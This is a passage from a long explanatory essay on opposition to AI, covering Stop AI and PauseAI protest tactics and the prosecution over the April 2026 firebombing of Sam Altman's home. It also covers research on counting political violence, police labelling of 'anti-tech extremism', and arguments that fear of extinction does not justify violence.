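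Whether AI is safe matters little to most opponents of data centres. A perfectly safe AI would use as much water as a dangerous one, so proof of safety would not address the Snyders' complaint. Building the data centre elsewhere might satisfy them completely, but it would not satisfy Kaufmyn. The anti-capitalist campaigners come closest to wanting less AI as such, but they object largely to who owns it and what the owners do with it.

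### The arguments over breaking the law

In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) writes that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, yet few of them are open to drastic measures. Kaufmyn made the same point in November 2025, when she said that she and her co-defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked her listeners what they would do.

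Many people who share the fear would say they would do whatever was most likely to work. A high estimate of the danger makes the choice of tactic matter more, but it doesn't favour blockades over lobbying. If there is very little time, spending a year on a tactic that fails is also a more serious mistake.

Stop AI's members therefore need reasons to think that disruption works, and one is the attention it attracts. Reichstadter credited the blockades with bringing the group's message to people around the world and with getting Altman subpoenaed. The group's record of attracting attention is mixed. About 20 Stop AI members attended the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. The group's national coverage came mainly from the subpoena and from Kirchner's disappearance, which it did not want to be known for.

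Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, gave Goldman another reason, which is that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible for someone who is frightened and thinks writing to Congress is hopeless. If Hall's account is right, Kirchner is a counterexample, because he had led the blockades and still lost patience, but his case alone can't show whether sit-ins calm more people than they frustrate.

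Those who oppose breaking the law mostly argue that only governments can stop AI, and that governments respond to broad public support. AI safety groups have traditionally worked behind the scenes with officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that some activists now want to build a mass following, as the climate movement did, but that others disagree. Stop AI has itself moved some way towards lobbying, and has begun to demonstrate outside San Francisco's City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, the legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She has particular hopes of the president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knows socially.

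Research on how disruptive tactics affect public opinion has mainly studied other movements. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protests for various causes. Readers supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property, because they identified with it less. In five of the experiments, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. These results suggest that disruptive tactics could make Stop AI itself less popular.

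PauseAI might gain support when other anti-AI groups use radical tactics. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how it affects support for moderates in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other one used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

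Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey can't prove that the disruption caused the change, but its results fit those of the experiments.

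The British public already knew Friends of the Earth, which had been campaigning for half a century, and nobody was likely to confuse it with Just Stop Oil. PauseAI and Stop AI are both new, and their names mean nearly the same thing. Comparison with Stop AI can help PauseAI only among people who know they are two groups, and after the April 2026 attack reporters were asking both the same questions.

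## What attacks on AI companies have there been, and how are they counted?

The best-documented attack is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, which burned a gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, who pleaded not guilty. Few other incidents are clearly connected to AI, and general counts of political violence provide little information about them. American police and intelligence analysts have begun to use the label "anti-tech extremism" for accused killers. Critics say they also apply it to people who complain about data centres.

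### The firebomb and the prosecution

According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

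The first part was titled "Your Last Warning" and had Moreno-Gama's name on it. It listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors, and its author wrote that anyone who urged others to kill "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman, in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a version to people at his former college in Texas the same day.

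So the stated motive was fear of extinction from AI. Villalobos mentions nothing in the document about jobs, water or technology in general. But the affidavit summarises the document in only a few lines, and includes only the facts needed to justify an arrest.

The document matters to the case because a burnt gate does not prove that anyone meant to kill. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes it as an admission that he had tried to kill Altman. But the document uses the phrase "killed /attempted to kill" and addresses the letter to Altman "if you make it", so whoever wrote it did not yet know how the attack would turn out. It is therefore better evidence of a plan than of what happened at the house, for which prosecutors have the camera footage.

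Moreno-Gama faces two sets of charges. The federal ones are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge is for an incendiary device, which federal law counts as a firearm, and he is not accused of having a gun.

The state charges are more serious. The suspect faces eight, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, and a San Francisco judge ordered him held until trial.

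His lawyers have emphasised his mental health from the start. At his first appearance in state court, on 14 April, his public defender said he was autistic, had been in a mental health crisis and was facing excessive charges (PBS News, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May, according to Rodriguez of the Associated Press.

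By July his lawyer, Diamond Ward, was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows a judge to suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defence was not yet asking for diversion. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors have to show enough evidence to justify a trial.

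Police also considered whether he had help. He had checked into a hotel in Union Square on 6 April, and two days later a young woman called to request a late checkout for him. Investigators were still trying to identify her in June, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend might have made it without knowing why he was in the city.

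Craig Missakian, the United States attorney, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime, but the finding can lengthen a sentence. The case may not fit that description, because a man who attacks an AI executive to frighten the company or remove the executive is not necessarily trying to influence the government. Federal law also covers violence meant to intimidate a civilian population, and prosecutors might argue that a published list of names and a "last warning" had that purpose.

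### Incidents with a weaker link to AI

There was also gunfire at Altman's house a few days later. The target and the timing don't establish why anyone fired, so they aren't enough to count it as an anti-AI attack. People shoot at or near houses for many reasons, and a man as famous and rich as Altman could attract an attacker who has no views on AI.

The target can be misleading about the motive in other cases too. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo. Waymo is an AI company by most definitions, and the fires did far more damage than the one at Altman's gate. But the crowd was there because of the raids, so counting the burnt cars as anti-AI attacks would mostly mean counting anger about something other than AI.

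Counting only attacks on companies that build AI models would be too narrow, because it would leave out the June 2025 arson at a Berlin microchip factory, which had an apparent link to alarm about AI. Sam Kirchner's alleged threats against OpenAI's staff are a separate kind of case, because no attack followed.

The Zizians, a small group around Ziz LaSota, are the most difficult case. LaSota had been on the edge of the Bay Area circles that discuss AI risk. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* describes LaSota as the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and links to multiple murders.

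None of the people whose deaths investigators have linked to the group worked for an AI company. They include a landlord killed in Vallejo, California, and a Border Patrol agent shot in Vermont after stopping a car, both in January 2025. The landlord had survived an earlier attack, allegedly by tenants connected with the group, and prosecutors say his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about it.

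Members of the group had strong opinions about AI, veganism, gender and the structure of the mind, but nobody has established that their opinions about AI led to any of the killings. A dispute with a landlord and a shoot-out at a traffic stop can be explained without them. The group's beliefs may have made its members more willing to use violence against anyone who got in their way, but that would not mean they killed people to stop AI.

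### What researchers have counted

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, keeps one of the longest records of terrorism in the United States. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (McCabe, 2025), which CSIS published in September 2025, analyzes 750 terrorist attacks and plots between 1 January 1994 and 4 July 2025. It defines terrorism as the deliberate use or threat of premeditated violence by someone outside government to achieve political goals "by creating a broad psychological impact" (reproduced on the website The Republic of Agora, 2025).

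The starting date alone makes the record a poor guide to anti-technology violence. It could include at most the last two of Kaczynski's bombs, from December 1994 and April 1995, which killed two of the three people he murdered. It omits his sixteen earlier years of bombing.

McCabe found that left-wing violence had risen from very low levels over the previous decade but was still well below the historic levels of right-wing and jihadist violence. A month later, *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence* (Jensen and Cooter, 2025) said that a recent report, evidently McCabe's, had "fatal analytic flaws" and risked feeding false narratives about political violence.

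Sorting attacks into left-wing, right-wing and jihadist works especially badly for attacks on technology. Kaczynski rejected both left and right. An attacker who fears that AI will kill everyone doesn't clearly fit any of these categories either, so a researcher who has to choose one will be recording a guess about the attacker's politics.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, uses a broader definition. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 incidents in the United States in 2025, including 39 attacks and 35 plots that did not become attacks. The attacks killed 50 people and injured 162. ISD included incidents linked to known extremist movements, online radicalisation or "grievance-based violence", and found them through public reporting and its own monitoring of extremists.

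CSIS's total averages about 24 incidents a year over three decades. ISD counted three times as many in 2025 alone. Some of the gap may come from a real increase, which a long-term average would obscure. But a definition that includes grievances also counts people whom a definition based on political goals leaves out, so comparing the two figures can't establish a trend.

ISD's comparison with its own figures for the previous year is safer. Incidents rose by 27 per cent, from 58 in 2024 to 74 in 2025. If incidents occurred independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a difference that big between two years almost one time in five. Deaths rose by 316 per cent, but a single attack can change a whole year's death toll. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, more than died in all the incidents ISD had counted for 2024.

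Another weakness of the figure for plots is that researchers can count a failed plot only if somebody, usually the police, discovers it. If officers start watching opponents of data centres more closely, they will probably find more plots among them, even if no more people are plotting than before.

None of these totals shows how many incidents had anything to do with AI. They also cover only the United States, so they would exclude the Berlin power cut of January 2026, whatever motive the saboteurs gave. That power cut was far more disruptive than anything that has happened to an AI company in San Francisco.

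Whether the firebombing of Altman's house is counted can depend on the definition used. ISD could include it as a grievance-based attack without deciding exactly what Moreno-Gama wanted. Under the CSIS definition, a researcher would need to find a political goal, and might hesitate if a court accepted that Moreno-Gama was psychotic. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count the incidents at the house and the headquarters as one attack or two. That choice would hardly affect a list of 750 incidents, but it could change the total by a fifth or more in a list of anti-AI attacks, which might have only a handful of entries.

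In October 2026, McCabe returned to the subject in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, which examined the record of anti-AI violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. The history is useful because there have been only a handful of cases, so one more attack or a quiet year can look like a trend. Researchers can compare these cases with earlier causes, but they have to decide which earlier cause AI resembles, and that choice may determine their conclusion.

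Other researchers study what people write online, as in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (November 2026). Posts are plentiful, so researchers can detect changes in them long before they could detect a change in the number of attacks. But one angry person can write hundreds of posts, thousands of people can share a joke, and hardly any of them will go on to hurt anybody. A rise in hostile posts is evidence about how people feel and talk. To learn whether it also predicts violence, researchers would have to check how often similar rises in the past were followed by attacks.

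### The label "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 *Wired* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. According to Gizmodo, a growing number of them appeared to link hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. Analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that the disruption AI might cause over the next five years could fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

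*Wired* did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public report on domestic extremism from the FBI or Homeland Security, which suggests that the category is new. It is also very wide. The New York bureau used the term in connection with LaSota's arrest and trial, while several fusion centres were tracking town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* raised the related worry that the analysts had grouped together people with quite different views and some online trolling.

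In December 2025, four months before the attack on Altman's house, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, sent one of the bulletins to police agencies across the country. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published its contents, and The Philadelphia Inquirer later confirmed that the document was genuine.

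The centre's analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested" in targeting AI data centres, but said they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the Philadelphia area. The area has about 16 data centres, and three more are proposed.

The analysts' evidence came largely from social media. One person had written about wanting to "burn down" data centres. An anarchist blog had called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, under a drawing of an old computer pierced by arrows. A local Facebook account had shared a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage AI infrastructure, but The Intercept found the same meme posted elsewhere with no connection to any particular building. The strongest evidence, because it concerned a specific site, was in the comments on the local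 post, where the analysts said people had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a potential target.

The analysts then listed signs that the threat might be growing. These included vandalism, "disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts and protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". The First Amendment to the American constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly, so the analysts were telling police to treat some lawful behaviour as a warning sign of violence.

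### The civil-liberties objection

Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that this was a dangerous attempt to portray protected activity as a breeding ground for something sinister. The analysts had written that internet users were discussing attacks of every kind, up to the use of nuclear material. Hetznecker thought this was exaggerated and saw no factual basis for such extreme scenarios. He worried that people would be reluctant to speak about the effects of data centres on their towns if they expected police attention.

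Under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the American government can punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A blog post urging everyone to smash their screens is almost certainly protected. Officers may still read it, since it is public. Hetznecker objects less to the reading than to the conclusion the analysts drew from the post and sent to other police forces.

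Some past cases support his view. Fusion centres have issued warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including people who opposed fracking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's columnist also cited the earlier surveillance of civil rights marchers and opponents of the Vietnam War.

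The numbers also support him. In a recent Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre as a neighbour, which is more than 180 million adults. Even on the very pessimistic assumption that a thousand of them were willing to attack one, an officer who picked opponents at random would choose, on average, more than 180,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. Complaining about an electricity bill is too common to help anyone find the few who are a threat.

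The political setting makes the label more worrying. Gizmodo noted that President Trump, whose administration has been friendly to the AI industry, had already ordered federal agencies to focus on political violence linked to views such as "anti-capitalism". Many people who oppose data centres also dislike capitalism. If officials favour one side of a dispute, a vague category could do a lot of harm even if every officer acted in good faith, because each report would cite the last one as evidence of a growing threat.

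### The officials' case

The Philadelphia police replied that fusion centres exist to help people understand emerging threats to public safety and infrastructure. Their spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said such assessments were meant to provide awareness, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct". The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

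There is a reasonable argument for this. Police who wait for a specific plot may learn of it too late, and a data centre is an obvious target for anyone who wants to damage the AI industry. The signs on the Philadelphia list also concerned an area rather than individuals. Attacks could be more likely where a dispute has become bitter, even though almost nobody involved is dangerous. If so, a rise in protests would justify checking security at the building site, but not opening files on the protesters.

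But if that was the purpose, the analysts didn't need to circulate particular people's posts. They also gave no evidence that boycotts or complaints about bills had come before attacks on data centres. Protest may even reduce the danger by giving angry people a lawful way to win, as many opponents of data centres have done.

The attack on Altman's house came after the alert and confirmed that someone might use violence against the AI industry, but it did not support the alert's list of warning signs. The accused man lived in Texas and allegedly went to a private house in San Francisco. He left a document about human extinction. Nothing in the federal complaint suggests that an officer would have noticed him by monitoring boycotts, planning meetings or complaints about electricity bills, in Philadelphia or anywhere else.

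Kirchner's case suggests that fellow activists are a better source of information. Other members of Stop AI knew him well enough to notice that he had changed, and they warned the police about him. Activists have less reason to give such warnings if they believe the police regard all of them as potential terrorists.

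## Does fear of extinction lead to violence, or justify it?

If prosecutors are right, fear of extinction from AI has motivated at least one serious attack, on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. But very few people who share the fear become violent, and nobody has shown that public warnings about extinction make attacks more likely. The fear doesn't justify violence. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would still need several more premises to justify attacking an AI company, and one of them, that the attack would make extinction less likely, is very hard to defend.

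Causing violence and justifying it are different things. A football fan may punch a referee because of a decision he thinks was wrong, but being right about the decision wouldn't justify the punch.

### Do warnings radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the people who warn of extinction share the blame for the attack on Altman's home. She told Goldman that when prominent writers constantly predict doom, it is unsurprising that a follower "is driven to extreme action". She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She thinks anxious young people who want a purpose can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to grasp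 how little time may be left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence.

Posts under the name of the accused man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, fit this account. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes one called "A Eulogy for Man". Its author expects AI to treat humanity as advanced civilisations have treated weaker ones, and blames "a few insecure men at the top". He ends by praising the Warrior, who is willing to kill and die for his ideas.

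The posts are good evidence of what Moreno-Gama believed, but much weaker evidence of what he would have done if he had never read a warning about AI, and Weiss-Blatt's claim depends on that. He joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack. What he read there may have frightened him, or he may have joined because he was already frightened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote that nobody knew how much each had contributed. If the defence is right that Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other danger instead. His beliefs could still explain why he chose Altman, just as Kaczynski's ideas explain his choice of targets better than his decision to kill.

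Other people have become violent over AI without any apparent fear of extinction. On 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, a man fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had just backed a data centre. Abrams (2026) reports in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that a note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" and that nobody was hurt. She adds that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project, but only one turned to violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

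Most Americans now think AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That is more than 130 million adults, so the fear very rarely leads to an attack. It could still make attacks more common, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. Suppose one adult in a billion would attack an AI company without hearing any warnings, and that warnings make this ten times as likely. Among 130 million frightened people, the expected number of attackers would rise from about 0.13 to 1.3. On these invented numbers, Weiss-Blatt should expect about one attack, but there would be about a one in eight chance of an attack even if the warnings had no effect.

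Surveys cover many more people than criminal cases do. Writing for GNET, Abrams cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is the best statistical evidence for Weiss-Blatt's position, but it is indirect. People fear technology for many reasons besides extinction, and hardly anyone who tells a pollster that violence is acceptable goes on to commit it. Something else, such as distrust of powerful people, might produce both the fear and the support. The two also don't always rise together, since American support for political violence fell before the 2026 midterm elections (Dolan, 2026, *Support for political violence drops across the board*), at a time when fear of AI was widespread.

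### Ignored grievances and talk of inevitability

Lubrano thinks people become dangerous mainly when nobody listens to them. He told Goldman that dismissing critics of AI as technophobes causes resentment, which can lead to extreme behaviour at the margins. He also said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. In *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), he notes that anti-technology extremism is decades old, so it can't have begun with the current warnings about AI.

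His example was the Luddites, who he said turned to violence after their concerns were ignored. The dates of their petitions and attacks fit that account only loosely, but recent surveys support him better. PsyPost reports a study of people who felt that politics did not respond to them. The angrier they were, the more they supported political violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries that linked such support to feeling that society excludes one's group. People's attitudes to politics could strengthen or weaken the link. Neither survey was about AI, but both suggest that frightened people who expect officials to listen are less likely to support violence than those who have given up on them.

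Many critics of AI feel ignored. The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security and extremism, found that much anti-AI commentary concerns the concentration of wealth and the indifference of local officials. PauseAI makes a related argument that it should exist because more people will act alone if they lack peaceful outlets. Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit that argument well, because he had found a peaceful group two years earlier and only posted messages there.

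The AI industry may add to the despair. Experts interviewed for Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) argued that people can become desperate when they keep hearing that AI will disrupt their lives and cannot be stopped. One of them, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, had set out a broader theory in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point. He complained that his colleagues had studied how terrorists might misuse AI but neglected how AI creates grievances, according to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026).

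"A Eulogy for Man" gives this view some support. It says that "since that choice has already been made for us", the next question is whether people should lie back and let it happen. It turns to the Warrior only after raising that question. But a reader could have picked up the same hopelessness from people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he expected everyone to die and did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

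Mowshowitz thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so plainly, but should stop calling the staff of AI companies murderers. The distinction is useful because the accusation gives frightened people someone to hate, which the forecast alone does not do.

Even if warnings radicalise a few people, it doesn't follow that nobody should give them. A doctor's warning about a harmful drug might lead someone to attack the manufacturer, but patients would still need to hear it. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. In an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said it would be inappropriate to blame the AI safety community. He added that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

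### The comparison with environmentalism

Environmentalists have been predicting catastrophe for more than half a century, and many of them have broken the law, so they offer a much larger sample than the few attacks over AI. Only four of the 11,562 illegal incidents in Michael Loadenthal's study of environmental and animal rights activists were fatal. Kaczynski carried out three of them, and Fleming has given good reasons for not counting him as an environmentalist. The fourth was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by Volkert van der Graaf, an animal rights activist who said he had acted to protect Muslims from persecution. There may therefore have been no environmental motive for any of the four attacks.

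Many of these activists believed the planet was in danger and had already decided to commit crimes, some of them serious, yet they almost never killed anyone. Expecting a disaster and being willing to break the law are evidently not enough to lead people to kill.

Loadenthal counted crimes, so his figures show how rarely activists' crimes were fatal, but they can't show how often frightened people become violent. They may also be a poor guide to people who act alone and have no record of activism.

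Radical environmentalists may also be unusually restrained because, in Fleming's view, their respect for all life makes them reluctant to kill. People who worry about AI don't necessarily share that respect, and someone who cares above all about humanity's survival could persuade himself that a few deaths were justified. Restraint also varies between similar movements. Fleming cites a study by Carson, LaFree and Dugan, who found that radical animal rights groups were more than five times as likely as environmental extremists to target people.

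AI also has more obvious human targets than climate change does. Millions of factories, farms and cars produce greenhouse gases, whereas the public associates advanced AI with a handful of famous executives. And some AI activists expect extinction within a few years, which leaves less time to be patient than most climate forecasts do.

Fleming thinks some environmentalists will probably kill people eventually. He gives the example of Pentti Linkola, a Finnish eco-fascist who wanted to preserve species by any means. If that goal is absolute, it can justify killing any number of people. Most environmentalists also fear the loss of species, but they don't think it permits murder. The risk of violence over AI may likewise depend less on how terrible a disaster people expect than on what they think preventing it justifies.

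### The argument from extinction to violence

Some people claim that anyone who sincerely expects extinction must approve of violence. An attacker can use this claim to excuse himself. Supporters of rapid AI development also use it against their opponents, arguing that people who warn of extinction and condemn violence can't mean what they say. Mowshowitz collected many such messages, including one that asked Elmore why she didn't go and bomb a data centre. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

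1. Advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Attacking the people or companies that build it would make extinction less likely.
3. There is no better way to reduce the danger.
4. The attacker can trust his own judgement about all this.
5. When the stakes are this high, the usual moral limits on hurting people give way.
6. Therefore the attack is justified.

Fear of extinction supplies only the first of the five premises in the argument for violence. Someone who accepts it but rejects any one of the other four can condemn violence without contradiction.

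Other critics argue that because belief in extinction could lead to violence, the belief must be false, or at least nobody should express it. Yudkowsky (2026) mocked this as the idea that the laws of physics prevent anything from being true if it might tempt someone to violence, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a post he published within days of the attack on Altman's home.

### Would an attack lower the risk?

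Yudkowsky's main argument against violence is that it wouldn't stop AI development, because everyone involved in building AI is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind decided to shut it down, Google would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it had been using. If a researcher died before making a discovery, another would make it a few months later.

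Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI with campaigns in which partial success is worth something. Activists who stop one coal-fired power station leave the world slightly cooler than it would have been. But he argues that stopping five per cent of AI research would not save five per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Being more certain of the danger would not make violence any more effective, in his view, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis.

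A reader objected that this comparison would not persuade an attacker, because Altman influences AI whereas puppies have nothing to do with cancer. A desperate person might hope that removing him would gain time or frighten other executives into stopping. The criticism of the analogy is fair, but neither hope is realistic. A company can replace an executive in weeks or months. To deter the industry, attackers would have to make every company in every country fear them more than falling behind its rivals, while companies hired guards and governments hunted the attackers down.

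An attack can also discredit everyone who shares the attacker's fears. After the attack on Altman's home, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that "doomers" should look at what they had helped to incite. Yudkowsky thinks some supporters of rapid AI development taunt their opponents into violence because they expect to benefit from it. He advises young people to notice that nobody would goad them into doing something that might stop AI.

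He also wrote that statistics show non-violent movements are more successful. One reader objected that violent movements that win get to rewrite their own history, and that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence. Another, who had reviewed studies of protest, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. The argument that people and companies are replaceable is a stronger one against violence, since the studies concern mass movements more than lone attacks on an industry.

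Moen suggests in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski didn't need to believe his revolution would succeed, because he thought almost any ruined world was better than a technological one. Moen compares this to escaping from a concentration camp, where the attempt is worth making even if it will probably fail. People who want to prevent extinction, by contrast, are trying to save the world they live in, so violence that fails to stop AI gains them nothing.

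### Are there better means?

Yudkowsky thinks only an international ban could work, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built nearby. His model is the system of agreements through which governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could prevent every country from acquiring them.

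Lawful campaigning has also achieved a little. When someone asked Yudkowsky about a proposed American ban on new data centres, he replied that AI in a data centre abroad could be just as dangerous. The proposal's backers later added limits on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his answer may have influenced them.

A lawful method with a two per cent chance of success is better than an attack with no chance. That remains true even if, as a desperate person may argue, politicians have had years to act and have failed, and perhaps will go on failing. Attackers would face the same political problem, because governments that refused to restrict AI would probably use their police and armies to defend it.

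### Can an attacker trust his own estimate?

Even someone who thought an attack might help would have reason to distrust that judgement. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose an attack would do harm, and a thousand frightened people each consider it separately. If each has a one per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, the chance that at least one of them does so is more than 99.9 per cent. The person who acts is therefore likely to be mistaken. Anyone who favours an attack when nearly everyone who shares his fears opposes it should suspect his own judgement.

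People who try to prevent a disaster can bring it closer. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried about the dangers of AI, and the company went on to speed up the race to build it. If well-informed people with years to think could misjudge the effects of a lawful plan so badly, a frightened man acting alone should have little confidence that violence would prevent the disaster he fears.

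Supporters of AI can also argue that violence would save lives. Mowshowitz reports that some of them have called anyone who delays AI a murderer, because it might cure diseases, and that an investor called for violence against the AI critic Gary Marcus. If a person's own estimate of lives saved were enough to justify an attack, it would justify attacks by both sides.

### Do moral limits give way?

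Philosophers disagree about whether it can ever be right to kill an innocent person to save others. Absolutists say it never is. Others, called threshold deontologists, think the prohibition no longer holds when enough lives are at stake. Human extinction would pass almost any threshold, so simply calling violence wrong won't persuade someone who holds this view. But threshold deontologists usually have in mind cases where the killing would clearly prevent the disaster, not cases where it has only a faint chance of doing so.

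Some people would defend an attack that is very unlikely to work by multiplying its chance of success by the number of lives at stake, but this reasoning can justify almost anything, depending on which tiny chances a person chooses to count. An attack with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people would save 8,000 lives on average. But it might also have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, for example by discrediting a campaign that would otherwise have won a treaty. The two chances would then cancel out, leaving only the harm the attacker was certain to cause.

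Self-defence permits only the force needed to stop a threat. Someone might argue that an AI executive is not innocent because his work threatens people's lives, but hurting him does not protect anybody if the work would continue without him.

Mowshowitz thinks violence would be wrong even if it worked. He says writers on AI risk usually emphasize its ineffectiveness because that is less obvious than its immorality, which almost everyone already accepts. He rejects the inference that these writers would support violence if they came to believe it worked.

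The inference is unfair, but emphasizing the practical argument is still risky. If people hear only that violence doesn't work, someone who becomes convinced that it would work has no reason to hold back. Yudkowsky chose the practical argument because he thought moral arguments would persuade only some readers. That argument is a sensible way to reach people who have talked themselves out of ordinary morality, but others need to hear the moral objection as well, because it doesn't depend on predicting whether violence would work.

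Moen thinks philosophers can often discourage terrorism more effectively by examining its premises than governments can by condemning it. Examining premises will do little for a man having a psychotic episode, but it might help the friend he argues with beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

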